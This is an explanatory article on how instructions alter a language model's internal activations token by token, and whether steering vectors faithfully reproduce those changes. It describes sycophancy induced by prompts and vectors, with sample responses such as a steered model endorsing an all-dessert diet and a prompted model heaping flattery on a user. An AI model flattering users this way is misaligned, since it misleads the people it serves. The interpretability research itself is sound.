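# How prompts change a language model's activations token by token, and whether steering vectors reproduce the change

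## What would it mean for a steering vector to capture what a prompt does?

Steering a large language model means changing how it behaves without retraining it. The usual way is to add something to the prompt, the text the model receives, such as an instruction to be polite or a few examples of the desired answers. Researchers call this prompt steering. They can also steer a model by changing its internal computation. As the model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, and researchers can add a fixed list, called a steering vector, to some of them before the computation continues.

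Prompts and steering vectors can both make a frank model flatter users, but they may not change its activations in the same way. Whether they do matters in practice because the two methods have different strengths. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) concludes from earlier comparisons that prompting is competitive with commonly used steering methods, and in some settings outperforms them, when text quality is also counted. A steering vector is much easier to study because it is a single direction, added at a known place and by a known amount. If a vector captured what a prompt does, it would be a compact description of the prompt's effect and perhaps a substitute for the prompt.

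### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software around the model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, so everything generated so far becomes part of the input.

Inside the model, each token has its own list of numbers at each layer, called its activation. In GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019 on which some of the early steering experiments ran, the list has 1,600 entries. Each layer computes something from the current activations and adds the result to them. Because layers add and do not overwrite, one can picture a running total for each token that grows from the bottom of the model to the top. This running total is the residual stream. Zhu and Zhu write one layer's work as two additions:

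$$\tilde h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_1^{(\ell)},\dots,h_i^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde h_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the activation of the $i$-th token at layer $\ell$. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each token's activation separately. Attention moves information between tokens. For token $i$, it computes a weighted average of vectors computed from token $i$ and the tokens before it. The weights depend on how well a "query" computed from token $i$ matches a "key" computed from each of those tokens. Each layer computes several of these averages in parallel, one per attention head. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into probabilities for the next token.

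With these two additions, a token can affect only later tokens, and only through attention. An instruction at the start of a prompt can therefore change the activation of a word in the answer only through attention, which *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) uses as the starting point for its method. The influence may be direct, or it may pass through a token in between that already carries information from the instruction. Either way, how much the instruction affects a given word depends on attention weights, which differ from word to word.

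### Flattery by instruction and by addition

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) tried to produce it with prompts and with steering vectors in Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. Their system prompt, which is text that a developer places before the conversation, read "You are an agreeable assistant that makes others feel good." The prompt for the opposite behaviour told the model that it thinks for itself and is always truthful.

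The other version leaves the text unchanged. A user proposes eating only dessert at every meal and asks the 7-billion-parameter model for its opinion. With a sycophancy vector added at layer 13, the model calls this a great idea and mentions how much cooking and cleaning up it would save. When the same vector is subtracted instead, it declines to recommend the diet and brings up sugar, calories and fat.

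The operation behind both answers is one line of arithmetic:

$$h_i' = h_i + \alpha\, v$$

The steered activation is the original activation plus the steering coefficient $\alpha$ times the vector $v$. The vector sets the direction of the change and the coefficient sets its size, while a negative coefficient reverses the direction. For example, if activations had only two entries, and a token's activation were (5, 1) and the vector (2, 0), a coefficient of 2 would give (9, 1) and a coefficient of −2 would give (1, 1). The layers above then run as usual on the altered activations. Heyman and Vandeputte call this constant steering when the vector and the coefficient are the same at every steered token.

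The dessert answers are a striking example, produced with coefficients of 2 and −2, and the average effects are smaller. GPT-4 rated the 7-billion-parameter model's answers to 50 open-ended test prompts for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 10. The mean was 0.58 without steering, 1.26 with a coefficient of 1 and 0.26 with a coefficient of −1. On multiple-choice questions put to the 13-billion-parameter version, the vector did not increase sycophancy. The model gave the sycophantic option a probability of 0.63 without steering, 0.67 under the flattering system prompt and 0.60 with the vector added. On the same kind of test for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, the vector raised the score from 0.57 to 0.83, compared with 0.79 for the prompt. For five of the seven behaviours in that experiment, combining the vector with the prompt gave a higher score than the prompt alone.

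### Making a vector and choosing where to add it

Panickssery and colleagues built their vectors from pairs of texts that differ in a single token. Each pair starts with the same multiple-choice question. One copy ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, the other with the letter of the opposite answer. They ran the model on both copies, recorded the activation at the answer letter, subtracted one from the other and averaged over the whole set of questions $D$:

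$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-)\in D} \big[a_L(p, c_+) - a_L(p, c_-)\big]$$

Here $a_L(p, c_+)$ is the activation at layer $L$ for question $p$ followed by the letter $c_+$ that shows the behaviour, and $c_-$ is the opposite letter. For sycophancy they used 1,000 questions. Subtracting removes what the two copies share, such as the topic and the wording, and averaging reduces the effect of quirks in single questions. The procedure is called difference in means because the average of the differences equals the difference between the two averages.

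Heyman and Vandeputte list several other methods that, instead of contrasting answer letters, compare activations under prompts that call for a trait with activations under prompts that suppress it. Although the resulting vector is computed from the prompt's own activations, averaging reduces them to one direction and one length, which discards the information about which tokens the prompt changed and by how much.

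*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier, simpler form of this steering method, called Activation Addition. The researchers skipped the averaging and subtracted the activations of one short prompt from those of another, for instance "Hate" from "Love". With the resulting vector added, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. They found that the activations for the desired property were less effective without the subtraction.

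Whoever applies a vector then has to settle three things: the layer, the strength and the tokens.

Both groups chose the layer by testing different ones. In GPT-2-XL, a vector for weddings worked best at layer 6, where more than 90% of completions contained a wedding word, compared with about 2% without steering. Panickssery and colleagues got their largest effects around layer 13 in the smaller Llama model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the larger one.

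Adding a steering vector too strongly ruins the text. At a coefficient of 100, another wedding vector made GPT-2-XL produce near-gibberish. But vectors that work can be surprisingly large. Turner and colleagues estimated that their anger vector, at the setting they used, was nearly ten times as long as the activations it was added to.

The two methods differ in which tokens they change. Activation Addition keeps a separate difference for each token of the contrasting prompts and adds these to the activations at the first tokens of the user's prompt. The contrasting prompts are usually short, so the method doesn't directly change the rest of the user's prompt or any of the answer. The vector can therefore affect the answer only through attention, much as a prompt does. Turner and colleagues saw stronger steering when they intervened at later tokens of the prompt, though changing the last one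 reliably broke the syntax.

Contrastive Activation Addition, the method of Panickssery and colleagues, adds one vector, with the same coefficient, at every token after the user's prompt, and doesn't add it to the prompt itself. For example, a vector for flattery is added just as strongly at a comma in the answer as at a flattering word.

Panickssery and colleagues wrote that steering so many tokens limits how strongly one can steer before the text degrades. They suggested that a smaller, better-chosen set of tokens might give more effect for the same damage. They also compared a refusal vector with the activation of each token in an answer that turned down a request to hack a friend's Instagram account. The tokens of "I cannot help" were positively aligned with the vector, while the phrase describing the hacking was negatively aligned. This measurement is of ordinary activations, so it doesn't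 show where a prompt changes them, but it gives little reason to expect those changes to be uniform across tokens.

### Three kinds of faithfulness

"Capturing what a prompt does" can mean at least three things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

Behavioural faithfulness means the steered model produces the same outputs as the prompted one. It flatters as much and on the same questions, and its text is as coherent. Activation faithfulness means the steered activations match the prompted ones, token by token. Mechanistic faithfulness means the steered model produces its outputs by the same computation as the prompted one.

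*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) discusses mechanistic faithfulness in a related setting, where researchers replace parts of a model with simpler approximations. It gives sorting algorithms as a familiar example of different methods that produce the same result. Sorting also shows how the three kinds differ. Bubble sort goes along a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. Selection sort searches for the smallest remaining item and swaps it into place. Given the list 3, 2, 1, both output 1, 2, 3, but their intermediate states differ, because bubble sort passes through 2, 3, 1 and 2, 1, 3 on the way, whereas selection sort needs only one swap. Given 3, 1, 2, both pass through 1, 3, 2 before reaching 1, 2, 3, so their intermediate states match too, even though bubble sort compares neighbours and selection sort searches for the minimum.

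The same gaps can appear in a steered model. A flattering instruction might change the activation at "great" a lot and at the next few words hardly at all, while a constant vector might yield the same sentence with an equal push at every word. That would be behavioural faithfulness without activation faithfulness. Training can also produce this outcome because, as Heyman and Vandeputte note, optimising a vector to make the prompted answer likely does not require it to reproduce the activations in between. Someone could also record the prompted activations of the answer at layer 16 and paste them into a run without the instruction. The activations at that layer would match exactly, but the pasted run has no instruction, so attention heads in lower layers could not have carried information over from it as they did in the prompted run.

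Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, write that "behavioral equivalence does not imply mechanistic equivalence." They distinguish an edit that changes the state a model computes from from one that merely biases the model towards some answer. Suppose a model is keeping a running total of 4, and an edit changes the stored total to 7. If the next step is "add 1", the model should now answer 8, and if the next step is "double it", the model should answer 14. An edit that only makes "8" more likely will favour 8 in both cases. A single answer can't distinguish the two edits, so one has to change the next step and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

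Heyman and Vandeputte measure how far a method's activations are from those under the prompt, although they write of the "mechanics" of prompt steering. They are therefore making a claim about activation faithfulness, along with a further claim about performance. Showing that the computation is the same would require other evidence.

The first claim to be tested is that popular steering methods are not faithful to prompting, because a prompt changes activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, while these methods apply the same strength wherever they intervene. The second is that a method that learns to imitate the prompt, and computes a separate coefficient for each token from that token's activation, reproduces the prompt's effect more closely and also steers better.

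## How is a prompt's effect on each token measured?

Saying that a prompt changes some tokens strongly and others barely requires a measure of its effect on each token. Comparing the answers a model writes with and without an instruction doesn't provide one, because the answers use different words. For example, a model told to flatter might respond to a user's poem with "This is great work." Without the instruction, it might write "The second verse drags." Subtracting the activation of "second" from the activation of "is", the word in the same position, wouldn't give a useful measurement.

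### One response, two runs

Heyman and Vandeputte avoid this problem by holding the text fixed. For traits such as sycophancy, they put an instruction before a question and have the model write a response. They then run the model on the finished response twice, once preceded by the instruction and question and once by the question alone. In these runs the model only reads the text, which researchers call teacher forcing, and computes an activation for every token at every layer. The prompt effect on a response token at a given layer is its activation with the instruction minus its activation without the instruction.

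The subtraction works for any token that both runs contain. If the instruction comes before the question, the question's tokens can attend to it, so their activations can change too. Zhu and Zhu focus on prompts where the instruction follows the question. The question's tokens then cannot attend to the instruction, so their prompt effect is zero.

Here is an invented example with five tokens and activations that have only two entries.

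| | This | is | great | work | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the instruction | (2.2, 3) | (1.2, 4) | (9, 1) | (3.2, 2) | (4, 2) |
| Without it | (2, 3) | (1, 4) | (5, 1) | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Prompt effect | (0.2, 0) | (0.2, 0) | (4, 0) | (0.2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Effect size | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.2 | 1 |

All five effects lie along the first entry and differ only in size. "Great" accounts for 71% of the total. The average size is 1.12, which is reasonably close to the effect on the full stop but not to the effect on any other token. The median is 0.2, which doesn't reflect the large effect on "great".

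### Accumulated and local effects

"The activation without the instruction" can mean two things, and Heyman and Vandeputte use both. Write $s$ for the instruction, $x$ for the question, $y_{\le i}$ for the response up to and including its $i$-th token, and $A_{\ell,i}$ for the activation of that token as it leaves layer $\ell$. The accumulated effect compares the prompted run with a run that never contained the instruction:

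$$\Delta^{\text{acc}}_{\ell,i} = A_{\ell,i}(s, x, y_{\le i}) - A_{\ell,i}(x, y_{\le i})$$

This is everything the instruction has done to the token in layers 1 to $\ell$. The sizes in the table are accumulated effects.

The local effect isolates one layer. Its baseline starts from the activations that the prompted run has reached at layer $\ell-1$, with all the changes the instruction has made so far, and passes them through layer $\ell$ without the instruction:

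$$\Delta^{\text{loc}}_{\ell,i} = F_\ell(a_i;\, S, C) - F_\ell(a_i;\, C)$$

Here $F_\ell$ is the computation of layer $\ell$, $a_i$ is the token's own incoming activation, $S$ is the activations of the instruction's tokens, and $C$ is those of all other earlier tokens. These activations all come from the prompted run. Heyman and Vandeputte describe the baseline as replacing the instruction's activations with those from an unsteered run. An unsteered run has no tokens where a prepended instruction would be, so the formula uses the simplest interpretation, that layer $\ell$ cannot attend to the instruction.

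Local effects don't simply add up to the accumulated effect. Suppose the table shows the activations output by layer 16, and the first entry for "Great" is 9 in the prompted run and 5 in the run without the instruction. The accumulated effect on that entry is 4. Given the prompted activations but no access to the instruction, layer 16 would have produced 8, so its local effect is 1. The other 3 come from changes that earlier layers made and that layer 16 passed on or amplified.

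The accumulated effect therefore measures how far a token's state has moved by a given layer. It is the right target for a steering vector added at a single layer, which has to supply in one step whatever the prompt has supplied up to that layer. The local effect shows at which layers a token picks up information from the instruction, and it suits methods that intervene at every layer. At least on the reading above, it largely misses information from the instruction that arrives through other tokens. The question's tokens stay in $C$ with whatever information they have already received from the instruction, so anything that "great" picks up from them at layer 16 appears on both sides of the subtraction and largely cancels. A local effect near zero therefore means only that little came directly from the instruction at that layer.

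### What can distort the sizes

Activations grow with depth. Layers add to the residual stream, so its length tends to increase, and Panickssery and colleagues note that the growth is generally exponential. An effect of 4 is a large change to an activation of length 10 and a modest one to an activation of length 40. It makes less difference to the model as well, because in Llama and similar models every attention and MLP block first rescales its input to a standard length. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the operation as

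$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the activation $h$ and $\lVert h\rVert$ is its length. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) concludes that very large lengths in the residual stream have a limited direct role in what the blocks compute.

One remedy is to divide the size of a change by the size of the activation. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) does this for the contributions of single layers in Llama 3.1 70B, dividing the length of what a layer adds by the length of the residual stream. Heyman and Vandeputte find that the absolute size of both the accumulated and the local effect rises in later layers, and they also report the sizes divided by the length of the prompted activation. In their heatmaps of the accumulated effect, they instead divide each token's effect by the total for its layer,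 which gives about 4%, 4%, 71%, 4% and 18% for the five tokens. These heatmaps show where an effect falls but not how strong it is, because a layer with effects a hundred times smaller in the same proportions would look identical.

The first token in a sequence causes a different problem. Sun and colleagues placed each vocabulary token at the start of the input in seven Llama and Qwen models. In every model, at least 98% of the tokens developed extreme values in a few entries of their activations, but the same tokens rarely did so later in the input. The cause is position, because a first token can attend only to itself. Attention therefore performs the same fixed operation on it whatever the prompt is about, and this pushes it in a direction that an early MLP block greatly amplifies. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) reports that the length of the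 first token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B peaked at 310 times the ordinary level.

If both runs open with the same start marker, the extreme values at the first token cancel out, because nothing comes before the marker in either run and its activations are identical. But if the question's first word opens the sequence in one run and follows an instruction in the other, it will have extreme values in only one run, and the subtraction will show a very large prompt effect that has nothing to do with flattery. Sun and colleagues report that full stops and newlines can develop extreme values too. This is a reason for some care with Heyman and Vandeputte's results, since they find strong effects at sentence markers and the first few tokens of the question, among other places.

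Gahtan and colleagues studied how similar a model's activations remain from layer to layer. They used two checks that would also apply to measuring a prompt's effect on each token. They left out the first token, and they rescaled every token's activation to the same length before averaging. The checks made a large difference in their study, moving Gemma-3-12B from about 17% above a reference value to at least 27% below it.

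An added instruction also shifts every token after it. If the instruction is 30 tokens long, the twelfth token of the input becomes the forty-second, so each token has to be compared with the same token in the other prompt, not the one at the same position. Mistakes here are easy to miss. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, warns about comparing two models whose chat templates differ. A chat template is the set of markers that software puts around each turn of a conversation, and one extra or missing marker shifts every later token. If the bottom row of activations in the example slipped by one place, so that "great" with the instruction was compared with "is" without it, the effect size would be 8.5 instead of 4 at "great" and 1.3 instead of 0.2 at "is".

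Even with the right pairing, some of the measured effect may come from the change in the tokens' positions. GPT-2 adds a vector for the absolute position to each token, so shifting a token changes its activation directly. Llama encodes position by rotating queries and keys, which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens, and distances within the question and the response stay the same. In both models, any added text also takes up some attention, whatever it is about. Heyman and Vandeputte's baseline has no instruction, so their prompt effect includes whatever effect 30 tokens of irrelevant text would have had. A baseline with a neutral instruction of the same length would separate that from the effect of what the instruction says. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) uses a similar control. It tests how a model's predictions change when the same text belongs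 to the user, the system or the assistant. For comparison, it measures how much they change when one ordinary word in a sentence introducing the text is replaced, for instance "hospital" with "school", over 32 such pairs.

The hardest problem is that the response comes from the run with the instruction. By the time the run without the instruction reaches the full stop, it has read "This is great work", which it might never have written. Its activation there may already reflect the flattery in the text, and subtracting it removes that part from the prompt effect, even though the instruction caused the flattery. Zhu and Zhu point out that changed tokens become context and shape what comes next. The subtraction leaves out this route from prompt to behaviour and measures only what the instruction adds beyond the words already written. The measured effect could therefore be too small at late tokens.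 It could also be too large, if reading praise that it would not have given puts the model in an unusual state. Only the tokens of the question avoid this problem.

Letting the run without the prompt write the response doesn't remove the difficulty, because the run with the prompt then reads unfamiliar text. Researchers who train a model to behave as if it had seen a prompt have used both approaches. *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs* (2025) uses responses written by the model with the full system prompt, as in Heyman and Vandeputte's procedure, while *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses responses written by the model without the guiding text. Measuring prompt effects on both kinds of response would show how much the pattern depends on which run wrote the text.

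### Measuring direction and predictions instead

Effect size ignores direction. Two tokens could move equally far, one towards flattery and the other away from it, and have the same size. Projecting the prompt effect $\Delta_i$ at token $i$ on a steering vector $v$ keeps the sign:

$$p_i = \frac{v \cdot \Delta_i}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The result is the part of the change that lies along $v$. In the example, a vector along the first entry gives 4 for "great", the full size of the change. A vector along (3, 4) gives 2.4, and one along the second entry gives 0. The projection therefore depends on which vector is chosen, and it misses any part of the change perpendicular to that vector. Panickssery and colleagues compared the tokens of an answer with their refusal vector, but they used activations from a single run rather than the difference between two runs, so their result is not a projection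 of this kind.

A third option leaves the activations aside and looks at predictions. Let $P_i$ be the model's next-token probabilities after token $i$ with the instruction and $Q_i$ those without it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_i \,\Vert\, Q_i) = \sum_{t \in \mathcal V} P_i(t)\,\log\frac{P_i(t)}{Q_i(t)}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary $\mathcal V$. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they separate. Suppose that after "This is" only two words are possible. With the instruction "great" has a probability of 0.9 and "fine" 0.1, and without it both have 0.5. The divergence is then $0.9\log 1.8 + 0.1\log 0.2 \approx 0.37$, with natural logarithms.

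Swapping $P_i$ and $Q_i$ gives 0.51, so a study has to state which order it uses. The value can also be extremely large if one run gives almost no probability to a word that the other favours. For these reasons, *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each set of probabilities with the average of the two and then averages the two results. It is the same in either order and never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69.

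KL divergence can be large at a token where the effect size is small, and vice versa. The KL divergence of 0.37 is at "is", where the model has to choose the next word, but the table gives "is" an effect size of only 0.2. At "great" the effect size is 4, but if "work" is nearly certain to follow in both runs, the KL divergence there will be close to zero. The change at "great" may still matter, because later tokens can attend to it.

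*Visual-OPSD* (2026) applies this measure to a model with and without additional visual context, using the same completion both times so that any difference must come from the context. In representative completions, the divergence was near zero at function words and high at spatial labels, object names and numbers. Reporting one value per text can easily hide such a pattern. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* takes the median over positions, which limits the influence of outliers but would also discard a prompt effect concentrated on a few tokens.

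### Does the change matter?

None of these measures establishes that a change is important. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) compared a reasoning model's predictions in different modes and sorted the tokens into mathematical, stylistic and other tokens. The stylistic tokens, which are the connecting words in reasoning text, contributed disproportionately large divergences. Writing "therefore" instead of "so" can produce a large divergence even if the model's reasoning is the same. With activations, part of a large change may also lie in directions that no later layer uses.

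Activation patching tests importance directly. One stores the activations of the prompted run, then runs the model on the same text without the instruction and, at one token and one layer, swaps in the stored activation. The layers above continue from there. If $P$ stands for the prompted run's predictions at some later point in the response, $Q$ for those of the unprompted run and $P^{\text{patch}}$ for those of the patched run, a simple score is

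$$r = 1 - \frac{D(P, P^{\text{patch}})}{D(P, Q)}$$

with $D$ a divergence such as the two above. A score of 1 means that the single activation was enough to restore the prompt's influence on that prediction, and 0 means that it restored nothing. One might patch "great" in the example and get 0.05, then patch the full stop and get 0.6, because the next sentence takes its tone from the full stop. The token with a quarter of the effect size would then be the more important one.

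The reverse test removes the prompt's influence at one token by pasting an unprompted activation into the prompted run. It can give a different result because, if three tokens carry the same information, each may be sufficient to produce the effect while none is necessary. A useful control adds a random vector with the same norm as the prompt effect at the same place, since a large enough change in any direction will disturb the output somewhat.

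The personalization study ran patches of this kind, swapping activations between a prompt that indicates the user's identity and a neutral one. It scored them by the change in next-token probabilities, because generating a full response for every patched layer would have taken too much compute. To understand what a prompt does at a particular layer, Heyman and Vandeputte recommend the related approach of imitating one layer's contribution at a time in a run that otherwise has the prompt.

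At least one experiment has supported a measurement of where an effect occurs, though the effect came from a steering vector rather than a prompt. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) examined a vector that improves the mathematical reasoning of Qwen2.5-Math-7B when added at the last layer. Over 1,000 problems, the vector raised the probability of the word "To" the most, and these increases were concentrated at the first token of the answer. Appending "To" to each problem without the vector raised accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, a substantial fraction of the vector's gain.

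## Which tokens and layers does a prompt change most?

Heyman and Vandeputte found that the size of a prompt's effect varied substantially from token to token in all three chat models they tested: Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). The prompts instructed a model to be evil, to be sycophantic or to hallucinate (make things up). These instructions came from an automated pipeline that Chen, Arditi and colleagues built for *Persona Vectors* (2025), a study of steering vectors for character traits.

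### Sentence ends and branching points

In the sycophantic responses that Heyman and Vandeputte show word by word, the prompt's effect was consistently larger at sentence markers, such as full stops. It was also larger at what they call branching points, where the response could turn towards flattery or away from it.

One of these responses answers a user who thinks traditional holidays have become too commercial and asks whether the model agrees. The prompted model replies that it senses the user's passion and wholeheartedly shares the sentiment. It praises the user for reflecting on what holidays mean, which it says takes courage and self-awareness. It agrees that consumerism has taken over many holidays, then writes "However" and compliments the user again for wanting to recover their true meaning. It closes by offering to talk about the user's favourite holidays.

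Places that look like branching points are easy to find in this text. Early on, the model writes that it wants to assure the user that it..., and the next word could begin either agreement or polite dissent. "However" is another candidate, since after a sentence of agreement it usually introduces an objection. The second of the two tokens in "consumerism" is not, because no choice about flattery remains after the first. These are only a reader's judgements, though, because Heyman and Vandeputte give no rule for identifying branching points. A reader who already knows where the effects are large could therefore find a branching point near most of them.

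The two categories also overlap. The model computes the first word of a new sentence from the activation at the full stop before it, and a new sentence can begin in many ways. A large effect at a full stop could therefore reflect the punctuation mark itself or the choice of what follows. Separating these explanations would require testing full stops after which the tone is already settled, and branching points in the middle of a sentence.

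These word-by-word displays cover two responses from one model, both sycophantic. Heyman and Vandeputte also plot effects for a few randomly sampled responses and report similar behaviour for other traits and models, but they give no number for how concentrated the effects are. One simple candidate is the effective number of tokens,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i e_i\right)^2}{\sum_i e_i^2}$$

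where $e_i$ is the effect size at token $i$. If all tokens have the same effect size, $N_{\text{eff}}$ equals the number of tokens, and if one token has the entire effect, it equals 1. For the invented sentence "This is great work.", with effect sizes of 0.2, 0.2, 4, 0.2 and 1, it is about 1.8 out of 5. An average over a few hundred responses would show whether a 200-token response typically has an effective number of 20 or 150. Heyman and Vandeputte write that prompts "barely intervene" on some tokens, and without such a number it is hard to tell how much of the text that describes.

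### Active and quiet layers

The local effect, the part that a single layer adds, also varies across layers. In each of the three models, some layers add almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question. These alternate with more active layers, in which the instruction changes many more tokens. Across the active layers, the strongest effects tend to fall on the same tokens.

The first question tokens may be an exception because they come right after the instruction and have few other tokens to attend to. If so, the large effects there come from their position and have little to do with the trait.

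When Heyman and Vandeputte averaged the effects over tokens, each model's curves across layers were very similar for all three traits. The local effect dips in the early-to-middle layers of the Llama models and oscillates in Qwen2.5. The accumulated effect starts to level off around the last layer with a high local effect.

In 8 of the 9 combinations of model and trait, the layer already chosen for single-layer steering was either the last layer with a high local effect or the one right after it. This makes sense because a vector added earlier would have to provide information that the instruction has not yet supplied, while a vector added much later would leave fewer layers to use it.

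The count of 8 of 9 overstates the agreement. Heyman and Vandeputte credit all nine layer choices to Chen and colleagues, who did not evaluate the 3-billion-parameter Llama. Heyman and Vandeputte picked layer 16 themselves for every trait in that model. This leaves six combinations with a layer chosen by Chen and colleagues, of which at least five agree. These six aren't independent tests either, because the chosen layer was 16 for all three traits in the larger Llama, and 20, 20 and 16 in Qwen2.5. If a model's curve hardly depends on the trait, its three traits provide nearly the same test.

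Some older results also point to the middle layers. In Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 32 layers, Panickssery and colleagues found that activations at the answer letters for a behaviour began to separate from those for its opposite about a third of the way up. For refusal, the separation appeared suddenly at layer 10. When they added a vector from layer 13 at other layers, it worked even better at some earlier layers, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggest that the model may already have used the relevant information by then. These experiments used steering vectors, so they show where a model can use a trait direction, which may not be where a prompt introduces one.

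### The end of the prompt

Many studies of instructions look at only one token near the end of the prompt. The last prompt token is a natural choice because the model computes the first word of its response from it. *Neural Transparency* (2025) uses the final token of the system prompt to predict how strongly a chatbot will show a trait. For each trait, the researchers generated 25 system prompts, five at each of five intended strengths. At each layer, they projected the final token's activation onto the trait's persona vector and fitted a line relating the projection to the intended strength.

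*Making Your LLMs More Objective* (2026) measures how system prompts that describe traits shift the activation at the last prompt token when the user makes a harmful request. Many traits moved the activation noticeably along the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. Across all the traits, four dimensions accounted for 77 to 79% of the variance of the shifts in the three models tested, so instructions for different traits move the activation mostly in a few shared directions. The measurements cover only this token, so they don't show how the shift compares with shifts at other tokens.

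*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) compares neighbouring tokens by how useful they are for making steering vectors, rather than by how much a prompt changes their activations. Every prompt in Llama 3.1 8B's chat format ends with the same few tokens, which mark the start of the assistant's turn. The researchers built vectors from the activations at each of these tokens and recorded how often steering succeeded. They also tried a method that uses attention to choose the token for each concept.

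| Source of the vector | Fears | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the turn's header | 74.5% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| The word "assistant" | 9.3% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Marker that closes the header | 10.3% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Newline | 12.1% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Token chosen by attention | 72.7% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

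The average includes a fifth group of concepts, people who love a particular place. For fears, moving one token to the right cuts the success rate from 74.5% to 9.3%. For personas and experts, the closing marker works better than the opening one. These tokens have no content of their own, so the differences must come from information each carries from the preceding text. A study that reads only the last token could easily miss a strong effect two or three tokens earlier. But a token can have a large prompt effect and still yield a poor steering vector, so the table is only indirect evidence about effect sizes.

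### What words are about, and what punctuation holds

Panickssery and colleagues compared the tokens of a refusal with their refusal vector, and the tokens of another answer with their vector for myopia, the preference for immediate rewards. They asked the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 whether it would rather have a small cake now or a larger one later. Its activations pointed away from the myopia vector where it chose the larger, later cake, and towards the vector at "just a small one now".

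In that last phrase the model is describing the option it turned down, so the similarity there seems to follow what the words are about rather than what the model prefers. Panickssery and colleagues conclude that the similarity reflects how much of the behaviour is "present" in a token. This is consistent with the large prompt effects at full stops, because the activation at a word like "now" may point towards myopia with or without an instruction.

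*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that commas and full stops collect sentiment from the phrases before them, although they have none themselves. The test used activation patching with the attention weights fixed, so that later tokens would attend to the replaced activations as they had to the originals. When no irrelevant text followed a phrase that expressed a preference, replacing the activations at the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing those at the phrases. With ten irrelevant tokens in between, the ratio rose to 0.63.

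*From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) found a similar pattern for personality. An internal feature that the researchers associate with conscientiousness was most active at tokens that were mainly at syntactic boundaries.

Neither study compares runs with and without an instruction, but they suggest a second explanation for the large effects at sentence markers. A full stop may store a summary of the sentence, including its flattering tone, that the model uses when processing later tokens. Under the branching explanation, the effect influences the choice of the next word. Patching the full stop could help distinguish the two explanations by showing whether the next word changes or only the text further on.

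### Forking tokens

Research on forking tokens offers a way to make "branching point" precise. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, define a forking token as one whose replacement by another probable token leads to a very different outcome. They start from one response $x^*$. At each position $t$, they replace the token with each sufficiently likely alternative $w$ and let the model finish the text many times. The average outcome after choosing $w$ is

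$$o_{t,w} = \mathbb{E}_s\big[R(x^*_{<t},\, x_t = w,\, x^{(s)}_{>t})\big]$$

where $x^{(s)}_{>t}$ is one sampled continuation and $R$ records its outcome, such as the final answer to a question. If the distance between $o_{t,w}$ and the outcome for the original token exceeds a threshold, $w$ is a fork.

Some forks in GPT-3.5's responses were where one would expect them. For example, whether a model writes that the current year is 2021 or 2024 determines whether it names Queen Elizabeth or King Charles as head of state. Other forks were at punctuation marks, spaces or the choice between "that" and "who". On one question, the most likely outcome was the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, up to the 34th token of the response, where the model switched abruptly to a wrong answer, Mia Sara.

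To find the branching points for sycophancy, one could let $R$ be a flattery rating. Suppose that after "I want to assure you that I", 95% of samples are flattering if the next word is "wholeheartedly" but only 10% are if it is "respectfully". The choice of that word is then a branching point. If "fact" and "truth" both lead to flattery 95% of the time after "In", the choice between them is not a branching point, even if the model is unsure which to write. Comparing the branching points with effect sizes would test Heyman and Vandeputte's observation without relying on anyone's judgement about the text.

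The model chooses token $t$ using the activation at token $t-1$, so a fork at $t$ should be compared with the prompt's effect at $t-1$. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives an example in Llama 3.2 3B, one of the models Heyman and Vandeputte used. While solving a maths problem, the model wrote "There are 4 friends" followed by a comma, and went on to forget the person whose birthday it was. When the researchers weakened a direction that favours common tokens, the model wrote "invited" instead of the comma and reached the right answer. The fork is at the comma, but the model chose the comma using the activation at "friends". Finding forks at punctuation therefore doesn't confirm that prompts have large effects on activations at punctuation.

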